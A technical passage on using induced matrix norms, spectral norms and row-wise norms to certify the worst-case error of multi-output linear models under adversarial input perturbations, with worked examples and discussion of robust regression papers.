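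The symbol ‖W‖₁ has several meanings. Depending on the author, it can be the largest column sum of absolute entries, which is the 1→1 norm and equals 4 here, the sum of all absolute entries, which is 7, or the sum of the singular values, which is 4.837. Published formulas can also contain errors. Lewis (2010), in *A top nine list*, collected proofs for all nine norms with exponents 1, 2 and ∞, found that an earlier list gave an incorrect formula for ∞→2, probably because of a misprint, and supplied the missing formula for 2→∞. For other exponents there is usually no exact formula. Truong and Duong (2026), in *On the Induced Norms of Matrices and Grothendieck problems*, derive formulas for every pair of exponents, but only for special families of matrices. One such family is the diagonal matrices, where each output depends only on its own input. If p ≤ q, the p→q norm of a diagonal matrix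 is its largest absolute entry, because the attacker does best by changing only one input. If p > q, spreading the change over several inputs does more damage. For a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, the 2→2 norm is 3 and the 2→1 norm is √10.

### From the change to the error

Let r be the residual, now a list with one entry per output. The error after the perturbation is r + Wδ, and the triangle inequality gives

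‖r + Wδ‖q ≤ ‖r‖q + ε‖W‖p→q.

This bound is always sound, but with several outputs it may not be tight, because the residual may not be aligned with the largest output change that W can produce.

Take the diagonal matrix W = diag(3, 1), a residual of (0, 4), a budget of ε = 1, and ℓ2 norms for both the budget and the error. The 2→2 norm is 3, so the bound is 4 + 3 = 7. To reach 7, an attacker would have to change the outputs by 3 in the direction of the residual, but W can move the second output by only 1. Spending the whole budget on the first input gives an error of (3, 4), of size 5. Spending it all on the second gives (0, 5), also of size 5. The attacker can do slightly better by mixing the two. With δ₂ = t and δ₁² = 1 − t², the squared error is

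9(1 − t²) + (4 + t)² = 25 + 8t − 8t²,

which is largest at t = 1/2, where it equals 27. The exact worst case is therefore √27 = 5.196, and the bound is 35% too high. If the residual were (4, 0) instead, the bound of 7 would be exact. Two inputs with equally large residuals can therefore have quite different worst-case errors, although the prediction change has the same certificate at both.

The triangle bound is never more than twice the exact worst-case error. Let z be the largest change that W can produce within the budget, so ‖z‖q = ε‖W‖p→q. The attacker can also produce −z, so r + z and r − z are both possible errors. Their average is r and half their difference is z, so the larger error has norm at least ‖r‖q and at least ‖z‖q. These are the two terms in the bound, so the worst case is at least half their sum. With ℓ2 errors, the factor is at most √2, because the attacker can choose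 the sign of z so that r·z ≥ 0, and the squared error is then at least ‖r‖₂² + ‖z‖₂².

Both limits can be reached. With W = diag(3, 0), a residual of (0, 3) and an ℓ2 budget of 1, the bound is 6 and the exact ℓ2 error is √18 ≈ 4.243. The largest error in any single output is 3, because the attacker can't affect the output that is already wrong.

With ℓ2 norms for both the budget and the error, the triangle bound is exact only if the residual is zero or lies along an output direction that W stretches the most. For other norms, a result of Bertsimas and Copenhaver about altered datasets covers the case where W is the identity matrix and the attacker therefore adds δ directly to the errors. In that case, if the error norm is ℓ1, ℓ∞ or the same as the budget norm, the bound is exact for every residual. For any other ℓq error norm and two or more outputs, it is too high for almost every residual.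 For example, under an ℓ∞ budget of 1 with a residual of (0, 4), the worst ℓ2 error is √26 = 5.099, compared with a bound of 4 + √2 = 5.414. For a general W, the bound can be too high even where it is exact for the identity, because W stretches some output directions more than others.

The gap also matters in training. A learner with one output can minimise the exact worst-case loss, but with several outputs, a penalty on the induced norm of W controls only an upper bound on that loss. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) uses the penalty approach, relaxing its robust problem for several outputs into ordinary regression with a matrix-norm penalty.

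### Computing the exact error

When both norms are ℓ2, finding the exact worst-case error means maximising ‖r + Wδ‖₂² over the ball ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε. Optimisation researchers call this a trust-region problem, after a family of algorithms that approximate a complicated function by a quadratic one and trust the approximation only within a ball around the current point. The squared error curves upwards in δ, so maximising it is a nonconvex problem, and local search can in general stop at a point that isn't the best. This problem does have a practical test for a global optimum, which is rare among nonconvex problems, as *A numerical study of radius update rules in trust-region algorithms* (2026) points out.

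The test uses a multiplier λ that is at least σ1², the square of the largest singular value. Every allowed δ satisfies λ(ε² − ‖δ‖₂²) ≥ 0, so

‖r + Wδ‖₂² ≤ ‖r + Wδ‖₂² + λ(ε² − ‖δ‖₂²).

The right-hand side no longer curves upwards in any direction, which makes its maximum easy to find, and that maximum is a sound bound on the squared error. In the example with W = diag(3, 1), the choice λ = 9 gives

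9δ₁² + (4 + δ₂)² + 9(1 − δ₁² − δ₂²) = 25 + 8δ₂ − 8δ₂².

The terms in δ₁ cancel, and the maximum is 27, at δ₂ = 1/2. Taking δ₁ = √0.75 ≈ 0.866 puts δ on the surface of the ball, where the added term is zero, so this perturbation reaches the bound. A poorer choice of λ still gives a valid certificate. With λ = 10, the error bound is 5.27, much better than 7.

Some λ always closes the gap completely. *Shared-Donor Inference for Fixed-Set Heterogeneity in Synthetic Difference-in-Differences* (2026), a causal estimation paper that requires the extremes of a quadratic over a ball, gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a λ to do this.

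*A Second-Order Cone Based Approach for Solving the Trust-Region Subproblem* (Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan, 2016) always uses the value that corresponds to λ = σ1² and solves the resulting convex problem over the ball. If the residual doesn't tilt the new function along the input direction that W stretches the most, the function is flat in that direction, and a maximum inside the ball can be moved along it to the surface. If the residual does tilt the function, the maximum is already on the surface. The new function equals the true squared error there, so the convex problem has the same maximum value as the original. The method needs one eigenvalue calculation and a standard solver for smooth convex functions, and its running time is no worse than that of the eigenvalue calculation, up to constant factors.

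The example with residual (0, 4) is known as a hard case, because the residual makes neither way along the most stretched direction worse than the other. The perturbations (0.866, 0.5) and (−0.866, 0.5) are equally bad. Many iterative methods have numerical trouble near such ties, but Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan's convex version needs no special treatment for them.

Other budgets call for a different approach. The error norm is a convex function of δ, so under an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ budget some corner of the allowed set gives the largest error. An ℓ1 budget has only 2d corners, each with the whole change on one feature, and a program can check them all. An ℓ∞ budget has 2ᵈ corners, which is manageable for four sensors but not for hundreds. The running example with a residual of (0.3, −0.4), a budget of 0.1 and ℓ2 errors gives:

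| Budget | Triangle bound | Exact worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.816 | 0.728 |
| ℓ2 | 0.823 | 0.733 |
| ℓ∞ | 1.000 | 0.860 |

In the last row, the largest prediction change comes from moving all four sensors in the same direction. The largest error comes from lowering sensor one and raising the other three, which changes the outputs by only (0.2, −0.3) but increases both existing errors.

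### Reusing a certificate for another budget

A user who has a certificate for one pair of norms can always convert it to another pair, because any two ℓp norms differ by at most a factor that depends on the number of entries. If a list of d numbers has ℓb norm 1, its ℓa norm is at most d^(1/a − 1/b) when a ≤ b, and at most 1 otherwise. For example, a perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of ε has ℓ2 norm at most √d·ε and ℓ1 norm at most d·ε. The same rule with m in place of d converts the size of the output change.

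Multiplying a certificate by an input factor and an output factor converts it to new norms. The input factor is the largest value the old budget norm takes on perturbations of size 1 in the new budget norm. The output factor is the largest value the new error norm takes on output changes of size 1 in the old error norm. The converted certificate is sound because each step replaces a quantity with one at least as large. It is seldom tight, because both conversions and the original certificate would have to be tight for the same perturbation.

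With four inputs and two outputs, converting the spectral norm of 3.226 in the running example gives a bound for every other pair:

| Pair | Conversion factor | Converted bound | True norm | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→1 | √2 | 4.56 | 4 | 14% |
| 1→2 | 1 | 3.23 | 3.162 | 2% |
| 1→∞ | 1 | 3.23 | 3 | 8% |
| 2→1 | √2 | 4.56 | 4.359 | 5% |
| 2→∞ | 1 | 3.23 | 3 | 8% |
| ∞→1 | √4 × √2 | 9.12 | 7 | 30% |
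| ∞→2 | √4 | 6.45 | 5 | 29% |
| ∞→∞ | √4 | 6.45 | 4 | 61% |

The converted bound for ∞→2 is too large because it includes perturbations that the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Conversion encloses the cube of allowed perturbations in a ball of radius √4·ε = 2ε. The worst point in that ball is about (1.95ε, 0.26ε, 0.26ε, 0.26ε), which changes sensor one by almost twice its permitted amount. For a tolerance of 0.4, the true norm gives a certified radius of 0.08 per sensor, while the converted bound gives 0.062. A user who relied on the converted bound and needed to allow for errors of 0.07 would therefore reject a model that is good enough.

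How loose a converted bound is depends on the weights. For the sum of the sensors alone, converting the ℓ2 certificate of 2 to an ℓ∞ budget gives 4, which is exact because the worst ℓ2 perturbation already changes all sensors equally. For the single-sensor output, the converted bound is too large by the full factor of √d, which is why the Cauchy–Schwarz bound was twice the true worst case. With 10,000 features, that factor is 100.

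According to *What Is a Matrix Norm?*, the 2→2 norm (the spectral norm) of a model with m outputs is at least its 2→∞ norm and at most √m times as large. If a model repeats the same output 100 times, and that output's weight vector has ℓ2 norm 1, its 2→2 norm is 10 and its 2→∞ norm is 1. If the user cares only about the worst single output, the spectral norm overstates the risk tenfold.

A certificate for an ℓ∞ budget also holds, with no conversion factor, for ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets of the same ε, since those budgets allow fewer perturbations. In the running example, the ∞→2 norm of 5 is therefore a sound but loose substitute for the 2→2 (spectral) norm of 3.226. The reverse substitution is unsound without the factor of √4. Multiplying the spectral norm by an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 gives a supposed limit of 0.323, but raising all four sensors by 0.1 changes the outputs by 0.5.

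## The spectral norm and budgets that weigh inputs unequally

When the budget and the error both use the ℓ2 norm, the induced norm of W is its largest singular value σ1, also known as the spectral norm. The singular value decomposition explains why. Each singular value σi comes with an input direction vi and an output direction ui, both of length 1, such that Wvi = σiui. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. Any perturbation δ consists of amounts c1, c2, … along the input directions, plus a remainder that W sends to zero. Therefore

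Wδ = σ1c1u1 + σ2c2u2 + …,

and by Pythagoras's theorem

‖Wδ‖₂² = σ1²c1² + σ2²c2² + … ≤ σ1²(c1² + c2² + …) ≤ σ1²‖δ‖₂².

The prediction changes by at most εσ1, and δ = εv1 reaches that limit. In the running example, each unit of squared budget adds 10.4 to the squared output change along v1 and 2.6 along v2, so the attacker uses the whole budget along v1.

Here v1 is about (0.97, 0.13, 0.13, 0.13), and u1 is about (0.42, 0.91). For ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation raises the first output by 0.137 and the second by 0.292, a change of size 0.323. Neither output reaches its own worst case, which is 0.2 for the first and 0.3 for the second.

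The two directions also show which weights affect σ1 most. A small change to the weight in row i and column j changes σ1 at a rate equal to entry i of u1 times entry j of v1, a fact Roth and colleagues use when training networks with a penalty on spectral norms. The rate is 0.88 for the weight of 3 and only 0.06 for the first output's weight on sensor two. Cutting the 3 to 2.9 lowers σ1 from 3.226 to 3.138.

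### Cheaper bounds on the spectral norm

Several simpler quantities bracket σ1 and need no singular value decomposition.

| Quantity | Value in the running example | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ℓ2 norm of a row | 3 | lower bound |
| Largest ℓ2 norm of a column | 3.162 | lower bound |
| Spectral norm σ1 | 3.226 | exact |
| Frobenius norm | 3.606 | upper bound |
| √(largest row sum × largest column sum) | 4 | upper bound |

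The row norm is a lower bound on the spectral norm because an attacker can always concentrate on one output. The column norm is also a lower bound because an attacker can always change only one input. More generally, the size of the response to any perturbation of size 1 is a lower bound, and the power method improves a trial perturbation step by step.

Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to each row of W gives a bound that uses the Frobenius norm. Output i changes by at most ε‖wᵢ‖₂, where wᵢ is its row of weights, and taking the square root of the sum of the squares of these limits bounds the change in the whole output vector by ε‖W‖F. An attacker could reach this bound by choosing a separate perturbation for each output, but the same perturbation affects every output, so the bound is loose unless all the rows are multiples of a single vector.

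The last bound is that σ1² is at most the largest row sum of absolute weights in W times the largest column sum. Since WᵀWv1 = σ1²v1, multiplying v1 by W and then by Wᵀ scales its largest entry, in absolute value, by σ1². Multiplying by W scales the largest entry by at most the largest row sum, and multiplying by Wᵀ scales it by at most the largest column sum. In the running example both sums are 4, so σ1² ≤ 16.

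Which upper bound is closer to the spectral norm depends on the matrix. If ten outputs each copy a different input, the spectral norm and the bound from the sums are both exactly 1, while the Frobenius norm is 3.16. In the running example, the Frobenius norm is closer. With ε = 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.35, that model passes if we use the spectral norm but fails if we use the Frobenius norm. With a tolerance of 0.31, a user who mistook the largest row norm for a certificate would pass the model even though its output can change by 0.323.

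### The problem of units

In a Euclidean ball, a change of 1 counts the same in every feature, which makes sense only if the features have comparable units. Suppose the four sensors measure lengths in metres and sensor one is converted to centimetres. Its readings grow by a factor of 100, and its weights shrink from 1 and 3 to 0.01 and 0.03. Every prediction stays the same, but σ1 falls from 3.226 to 1.732. If sensor one were in kilometres instead, σ1 would be about 3,162. The worst direction also changes with the units, and in centimetres it consists almost entirely of sensors two to four.

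These values are all correct, but they apply to different sets of changes. A budget of 0.1 lets sensor one change by 0.1 metres in the first case and by 0.1 centimetres in the second. If nobody chose the units with an attacker or a fault in mind, the changes the certificate covers may not match the ones an attacker or a fault would cause.

The correction for units has to go into the budget rather than the measure of W, because a bound on the output must depend on the scale of W. *A Generalized Matrix Inverse that is Consistent with Respect to Diagonal Transformations* (2026) defines "unit-invariant" singular values, which stay the same under any nonzero rescaling of rows and columns. Ordinary singular values stay the same under rotations but not under such rescaling. The unit-invariant values cannot replace σ1 in a certificate. Multiplying every weight by ten rescales the rows, so it leaves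 these values unchanged while the worst-case output change grows tenfold.

### Ellipsoidal budgets and weighted losses

An ellipsoidal budget has the form ‖Gδ‖₂ ≤ ε, where G is an invertible d × d matrix. If G is diagonal, a large entry restricts changes to the corresponding feature more tightly, so the permitted perturbations form an ellipsoid that is narrow along that feature's axis. The user can also weight the outputs by measuring the error as ‖V·error‖₂, where V is an invertible matrix.

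The worst case follows from a change of variables. Let z = Gδ, so that δ = G⁻¹z. The budget becomes ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε, an ordinary ball, and the weighted prediction change becomes

VWδ = VWG⁻¹z.

This is the Euclidean problem again with the matrix VWG⁻¹ in place of W, so the largest weighted change is exactly ε‖VWG⁻¹‖, where ‖·‖ is the spectral norm. The worst perturbation is εG⁻¹s, where s is the input direction for the largest singular value of VWG⁻¹. Alfeld and colleagues prove this as their second theorem. They state it for the squared loss, so their worst case is ε²‖VWG⁻¹‖², and doubling the budget quadruples it. (Invertible V and G never change the rank of W, whatever they do to its norm.)

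Suppose sensor one is twice as accurate as the others. Then G = diag(2, 1, 1, 1), and

```
WG⁻¹ =   0.5   1   1   1
         1.5   0   0   0
```

The spectral norm falls from 3.226 to 1.911. For ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation is about (0.030, 0.046, 0.046, 0.046), which now changes sensor one less than the other sensors. If errors in the second output also count double, V = diag(1, 2) and the norm rises to 3.061.

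A change of units no longer matters, provided that the user converts the budget along with the data. If sensor one is measured in centimetres instead of metres, its weights shrink by a factor of 100, and so does its entry in G, from 2 to 0.02. The two factors cancel in WG⁻¹. If each diagonal entry of G is one over an input tolerance and each diagonal entry of V is one over an output tolerance, the entries of VWG⁻¹ have no units.

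Under the ellipsoidal budget, one sensor can be off by its full tolerance only if the others have no error. If all four may be off by their full tolerance at once, the right budget is a box, ‖Gδ‖∞ ≤ ε. The same substitution works, with the ∞→2 norm of VWG⁻¹ in place of the spectral norm.

### Where the weights in G come from

Dividing each feature by its standard deviation, the usual practice, amounts to choosing a diagonal G. This removes the dependence on units, but the budget then reflects how much each feature varies in the data, which may be quite different from how far an attacker can change it or how accurately an instrument measures it. Standardising also works poorly for categorical features. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) points out that switching a category from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 0) always has the same large ℓ2 size, whereas a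 numerical feature can change by any small amount.

Another option takes account of correlations. Mahalanobis distance measures δ as √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and corresponds to any G with GᵀG = Σ⁻¹. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) proposes it for checking whether an altered input still resembles ordinary data. For a linear model, the resulting certificate has a simple meaning. With unweighted errors, ‖WG⁻¹‖² is the largest eigenvalue of

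WG⁻¹(WG⁻¹)ᵀ = WΣWᵀ,

which is the covariance matrix of the model's own predictions. For one output, the worst-case change is therefore ε times the standard deviation of the predictions. For several, it is ε times the largest standard deviation of any combination of outputs whose coefficients have ℓ2 size 1.

Whether this budget is sensible depends on the threat. Suppose the four sensor readings each have variance 1 and every pair has correlation 0.9. A Mahalanobis budget of 0.1 then lets an attacker raise all four readings by 0.096, but change sensor one alone by only 0.036. The certificate for the two outputs rises from 0.323 to 0.483, because the budget now allows larger common shifts, and the sum is sensitive to those. This budget fits an attacker who wants the altered readings to look ordinary, but not a broken sensor, whose errors need not follow the usual correlations.

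Researchers disagree about whether a budget should allow smaller or larger changes to important features. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) considers an attacker who has to get past a human reviewer. It multiplies each change by the likelihood that an expert will inspect that feature, so the features that experts care about can change the least. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, by Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), includes a version that permits larger changes to features that correlate strongly with the label, which prepares a model for attacks on the features that matter most to its decision.

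Erdemir and colleagues also tested whether a better-shaped budget helps in practice. They trained neural networks to recognise malicious PDF files and attacked them with a program that edits the files themselves, so the changes were not bounded by any norm on the features. A normally trained network caught 11.1% of the altered files. Adversarial training with a Euclidean budget raised this to 87.4%, and a Mahalanobis budget based on harmless files raised it to 92.9%, with slightly better accuracy on unaltered files. The two training budgets had about the same average Euclidean size, so the gain from 87.4% to 92.9% came from the shape of the Mahalanobis budget.

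For the same spam-detection network and ε = 0.3, Erdemir and colleagues obtained certificates for 35% of 1,000 spammers under the plain budget and 80% under the Mahalanobis budget. They describe the larger margins as tighter bounds. But the two budgets permit different perturbations, so the increase doesn't show that the network is safer or that the bounding method is more precise.

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) measures perturbations by their cost to the attacker, and notes that raising a feature may cost more than lowering it. No choice of G can represent such a threat exactly, because a norm gives δ and −δ the same size. The user can still get a sound certificate by enclosing the affordable perturbations in an ellipsoid, but the certificate will usually be loose.

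### Which input to verify

A defender may be able to change the budget as well as measure it. Alfeld and colleagues consider a forecaster who can check one input against a trusted source, which stops the attacker from altering it. The forecaster knows which perturbations are possible but not what the attacker wants. The worst case doesn't depend on the attacker's goal, because the damage cannot exceed the largest prediction change within the budget, and an attacker whose target is the prediction this change produces would cause exactly that much damage.

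Any change to a checked input j must exceed the budget, which corresponds to an infinite entry in G and a zero entry in G⁻¹. The formula uses only G⁻¹, so the infinite entry never appears in the calculation. To choose which input to check, the defender sets row j and column j of G⁻¹ to zero for each candidate j in turn and picks the one that leaves the smallest norm.

In their two-day example, a model uses the stock prices on Wednesday and Thursday to forecast Friday as 1.5 × Thursday − Wednesday. It then forecasts Saturday as 1.5 × the Friday forecast − Thursday. Substituting the first forecast into the second gives

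```
W =   −1      1.5
      −1.5    1.25
```

where the columns are Wednesday and Thursday. With V and G equal to the identity and ε = 1, the squared worst case is the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW. The diagonal entries of WᵀW are 3.25 and 3.8125, and the other two are −3.375, so the eigenvalues solve λ² − 7.0625λ + 1 = 0, and the larger one is 6.92. The attacker reaches it by lowering Wednesday's price by 0.68 and raising Thursday's by 0.74, which pushes both forecasts up.

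| Defence | Squared worst case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.92 | 2.63 |
| Verify Wednesday | 3.81 | 1.95 |
| Verify Thursday | 3.25 | 1.80 |

After either check, only one column of W remains, and the worst-case change is the length of that column. Verifying Thursday is better. It cuts the squared loss by 53% but the worst-case change by only 31%.

The same distinction applies to the futures markets, where the reported cuts of 78 to 97% are in squared loss. Alfeld and colleagues fitted a model to about a month of daily prices in each market, using five past days to forecast the next seven, and then verified the best day. The size of the worst change fell by between about 53%, for the Russian rouble, and about 83%, for silver. These percentages do not depend on the budget, because ε² multiplies the loss both before and after the defence. They compare computed worst cases for one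 fitted model per market, not real attacks.

In all ten futures markets, the best day to verify was the most recent one, which also had the largest coefficient. This might suggest always verifying the most recent day, or always verifying the day with the largest coefficient. Alfeld and colleagues tested both rules on 10,000 models with random coefficients, keeping only stationary models, whose forecasts do not grow without limit. The day with the largest coefficient was best in only 55% of the models, and the most recent day was best in 49%. In 24%, neither rule was right. Both rules still beat picking one of the five days at random, which would be right 20% of the time. The rules named the same day in 31% of the models and were both right in 29%, so when they agreed, they were right roughly nine times out of ten. They agreed in all ten futures markets, so those markets could not have shown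 how often either rule fails.

The two-day model shows how the largest coefficient can mislead. Let Friday's forecast be a × Thursday + b × Wednesday, with the same rule applied again for Saturday. Comparing the lengths of the two columns shows that, for nonzero a, verifying Thursday is better exactly when

(b − 1)² < a² + 2.

When a = 0.3 and b = 0.6, Thursday is the better day to verify, even though Wednesday has the larger coefficient. Thursday's price affects Saturday's forecast both directly and through Friday's forecast. Its total weight is 0.69, compared with 0.18 for Wednesday's price. The boundary between the two choices is a hyperbola, which fits the curved "bat-wing" pattern that Alfeld and colleagues found when they mapped the best choice over a grid of coefficients.

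### Learning weights with a small spectral norm

Alfeld and colleagues take the weights as fixed, but *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) shows that the spectral norm also has a role in choosing them. In the paper's setting, a learner fits a linear model with several outputs to one distribution of inputs and targets, then uses it on another. The order-2 Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is at most ε, which limits the root mean square of the changes to inputs and targets together. The learner's score is its regret, which is the model's mean squared error on the new distribution minus that of the best linear model for that distribution.

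As with the square-root lasso, ε limits an average over the inputs rather than the perturbation to each one. For a fixed model, if the input perturbations have a root mean square of ε, the prediction changes have a root mean square of at most εσ1.

For small ε, Nietert and Kuhn prove that the lowest worst-case regret any method can achieve is approximately κε², where

κ = 1 + the largest eigenvalue of (WWᵀ + R/s).

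Here W holds the best weights for the distribution, R is the matrix of average products of the residuals, and s is the smallest eigenvalue of the corresponding matrix for the inputs. The 1 comes from perturbing the targets, and the eigenvalue from perturbing the inputs. If the best model fits perfectly, R is zero and the sensitivity to input perturbations is exactly σ1².

With noise, sensitivity can come from an input with a small mean square as well as from a large spectral norm. In the running example, with uncorrelated inputs of mean square 1 and uncorrelated residuals of mean square 0.25, κ = 1 + 10.41 + 0.25 = 11.66. If one input has a mean square of only 0.01, the last term becomes 25 and κ rises to 36.4, although the weights are the same. The data barely constrain the weight of an input that is always close to zero, so a small perturbation can change the fitted weight a lot.

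A second result separates what the learner controls from what it doesn't. For any model with weights A, the square root of the regret differs between two distributions by at most (2√κ + ‖A‖) times the distance between them, where ‖A‖ is the spectral norm and κ belongs to one of the distributions. The learner cannot change κ but can keep ‖A‖ small. Nietert and Kuhn therefore propose minimising

mean squared error + ε²‖A‖².

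They prove that the regret of this method is at most a constant times κε² for every ε, and that no method can improve on this rate over all distributions with condition number up to κ. The constant in their proof is 36, so the result is a better guide to how regret grows than to its size.

Ordinary least squares has no such guarantee, because it can give an arbitrarily large weight to an input that barely varies. Standard distributionally robust regression minimises the worst-case error instead of the regret. With m outputs, at least as many inputs and κ ≥ 2, it can be worse than the best rate by a factor of about √m. Unpredictable noise in the targets causes this gap. The noise adds equally to every model's error and so cancels from the regret, but it still influences which model minimises the worst-case error. With one output, or when the noise is concentrated in a few combinations of outputs,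 standard robust regression also achieves the best rate.

The penalty acts only on the largest singular values. At each step, the training algorithm improves the fit, then computes a ceiling and lowers every singular value above it to the ceiling. In the running example, a step with a strength of 1/4 would lower σ1 from 3.226 to 2.151 and leave σ2 at 1.611. A penalty on the squared Frobenius norm would shrink both by the same factor.

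Nietert and Kuhn's main simulation uses a construction from their proofs, in which an adversary shrinks one input in the training data. With 200 inputs, 200 outputs and unlimited data, their formulas give a regret of 7.6 for least squares and 0.003 for the spectral penalty with the correct ε. When they gave the robust methods a far too large ε, least squares outperformed them. They also predicted hourly network traffic at up to 268 Czech institutions after halving one of the recorded packet counts. The spectral penalty again beat both least squares and standard robust regression as the number of outputs grew, but by a smaller margin than in the simulation.

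## Row-wise norms for single outputs and top-scoring classes

Each output of a linear model is itself a linear model with one output, so the dual-norm argument applies to it directly. If wᵢ is row i of W, a perturbation δ changes output i by wᵢ·δ. Under a budget of ε, output i moves by at most ε‖wᵢ‖∗, and some allowed perturbation reaches this bound. The largest of these row norms is therefore the p→∞ induced norm of W. For an ℓ2 budget, some papers write it as L2,∞. *Improve the Robustness and Accuracy of Deep Neural Network with L2,∞ Normalization* (2020) uses it to constrain the weight matrices of neural networks.

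### A tolerance for each output

Suppose the two outputs of the running example have tolerances of 0.45 and 0.32, and each sensor may be off by 0.1. The row bounds are 0.4 and 0.3, so both outputs stay within tolerance. The ∞→∞ norm alone gives a bound of 0.4 on the change in each output, which exceeds the second tolerance. The ∞→2 norm gives a bound of 0.5, which exceeds both.

All outputs stay within their tolerances under every allowed perturbation if and only if each row passes its own test, so checking the rows separately gives an exact answer here. The certified radius is the smallest ratio of an output's tolerance to the dual norm of its row, in this case 0.32/3 ≈ 0.107.

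However, each row bound limits one output separately, so the bounds don't show which changes can happen together. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the worst perturbation for the first output changes every sensor by 0.05, which moves the first output by 0.2 and the second by 0.15. The worst perturbation for the second output changes only sensor one and moves the first output by 0.1 and the second by 0.3. No allowed perturbation moves the first by 0.2 and the second by 0.3 at once. The row bounds enclose a rectangle of output changes, but the possible changes fill an ellipse that touches all four sides and covers 68% of the rectangle's area.

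Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, raising all four sensors by 0.1 reaches both row bounds, 0.4 and 0.3. But no perturbation raises the first output by 0.4 and lowers the second by 0.3, because sensor one would have to go up and down at once. For a user who monitors the gap between the outputs, the row bounds alone give a limit of 0.7 on its change. The gap is also a linear output, with weights (−2, 1, 1, 1), and multiplying their dual norm, 5, by the budget gives the true limit of 0.5.

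### A bound on the whole output vector

The row norms can still be combined into a bound on all the outputs. No entry of Wδ exceeds its row bound in absolute value, and the ℓq norm of a list never falls when its absolute entries grow. Therefore

‖Wδ‖q ≤ ε × the ℓq norm of the list (‖w₁‖∗, …, ‖wₘ‖∗).

We can call the factor after ε the row aggregate. It is always sound. For q = ∞ it is the largest row norm, which is exact. For any finite q it is exact only if a single perturbation reaches every row bound at once, and whether one exists depends on the budget:

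| Budget | The row aggregate is exact when | Row norms, running example | Aggregate in ℓ2 | True norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | one column contains the largest absolute weight of every row | 1 and 3 | 3.162 | 3.162 |
| ℓ2 | all rows are multiples of one vector | 2 and 3 | 3.606 | 3.226 |
| ℓ∞ | no column mixes positive and negative weights, if necessary after reversing the signs of whole rows | 4 and 3 | 5 | 5 |

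The aggregate in the ℓ2 row is the Frobenius norm. The row aggregate is exact under an ℓ∞ budget for every matrix without negative weights.

The aggregate overestimates the p→q norm by at most a factor of m^(1/q). A perturbation that moves one output by its row bound moves the whole output vector at least as far, so each of the m row norms is at most the p→q norm. With two outputs and ℓ2 errors, the factor is at most √2.

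### Two routes to the same bound

For an ℓ∞ budget and an ℓ2 error, the row aggregate and the spectral norm multiplied by √d are both simple bounds, and either may be tighter. The running example can be compared with a two-input model that outputs the sum and difference of its inputs, so its rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1).

| Rows of W | Row aggregate | Spectral norm × √d | True ∞→2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
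| (1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 0, 0, 0) | 5 | 6.45 | 5 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 2.83 | 2 | 2 |

In the second model, raising both inputs by 1 changes the sum by 2 and leaves the difference unchanged, while raising one and lowering the other by 1 changes only the difference, also by 2. Each row bound is 2, but when one output reaches its bound, the other doesn't move. The row aggregate of √8 ≈ 2.83 combines the bounds as if both were reached together, so it is too high by a factor of √2, the largest possible for two outputs. The spectral route is exact because this matrix stretches every direction by √2, including those toward the corners of the ℓ∞ budget.

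The gap grows with the number of outputs. For a 64 × 64 matrix with entries of ±1 and perpendicular rows, the row aggregate is 512, while the spectral route gives the true value of 64. The spectral route can be too high by the same factor of eight, since it overestimates by a factor of √d when only one input has any weight.

Both bounds are sound, so a user can take the smaller one. A user can also split the outputs into groups, take the smaller bound for each group, and combine these bounds as the square root of the sum of their squares. For a model that contains both of the models above, acting on separate inputs, this gives the exact value, √(5² + 2²) ≈ 5.39. The row aggregate gives 5.74, and the spectral bound gives 7.90.

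Steunou and colleagues use another bound on the ∞→2 norm, the sum of the ℓ2 norms of the columns. It is never tighter than the row aggregate, because the vector of row ℓ1 norms is the sum of the columns with every weight replaced by its absolute value, and by the triangle inequality the ℓ2 norm of a sum is at most the sum of the ℓ2 norms. For the running example, the column bound is 6.16 and the row aggregate is 5.

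### Row norms as a training penalty

Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Robustified Multivariate Regression and Classification Using Distributionally Robust Optimization*, penalise aggregates like these when they fit a linear model with several outputs. The attacker may shift the training distribution, over both inputs and targets, by an order-1 Wasserstein distance of at most ε. The loss depends on the error vector and grows at most in proportion to that vector's ℓr norm, which also measures distances between data points.

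Their coefficient matrix B has one column for each output, so it is the transpose of W, and their norms of columns of B are norms of rows of W. To include changes in the targets, they attach an identity matrix to the weights. The error y − Wx is then a linear function of the combined list (x, y), with the matrix [−W  I]. In the running example, the rows of this matrix are (−1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 0) and (−3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1).

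If the loss is the ℓr norm of the error, the worst-case loss is exactly the average training loss plus ε times the r→r norm of [−W  I]. This norm is the fastest rate at which the loss can grow, and an attacker can come arbitrarily close to that rate by moving a tiny share of the probability a very long way in the worst direction. The worst case stays finite at order 1 because the loss isn't squared. Chen and Paschalidis bound the growth rate instead of computing it, which is why they call their method a relaxation. They minimise an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and the solution may differ from that of the original robust problem.

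They offer two upper bounds. One is the row aggregate of [−W  I], with the dual norm for each row and the ℓr norm across rows. The other adds up the absolute weights in each column and takes the dual norm of the list of column totals. For the running example with r = 2, these are the values:

| Penalty factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact (spectral norm of [−W  I]) | 3.377 |
| Row aggregate (Frobenius norm of [−W  I]) | 3.873 |
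| Dual norm of the column totals | 4.583 |

*Distributionally Robust Learning* compares the two bounds in general. At r = 1, the column version is the exact 1→1 norm, so it is at least as tight as the row aggregate. For r ≥ 2, the row aggregate is at least as tight as the column version.

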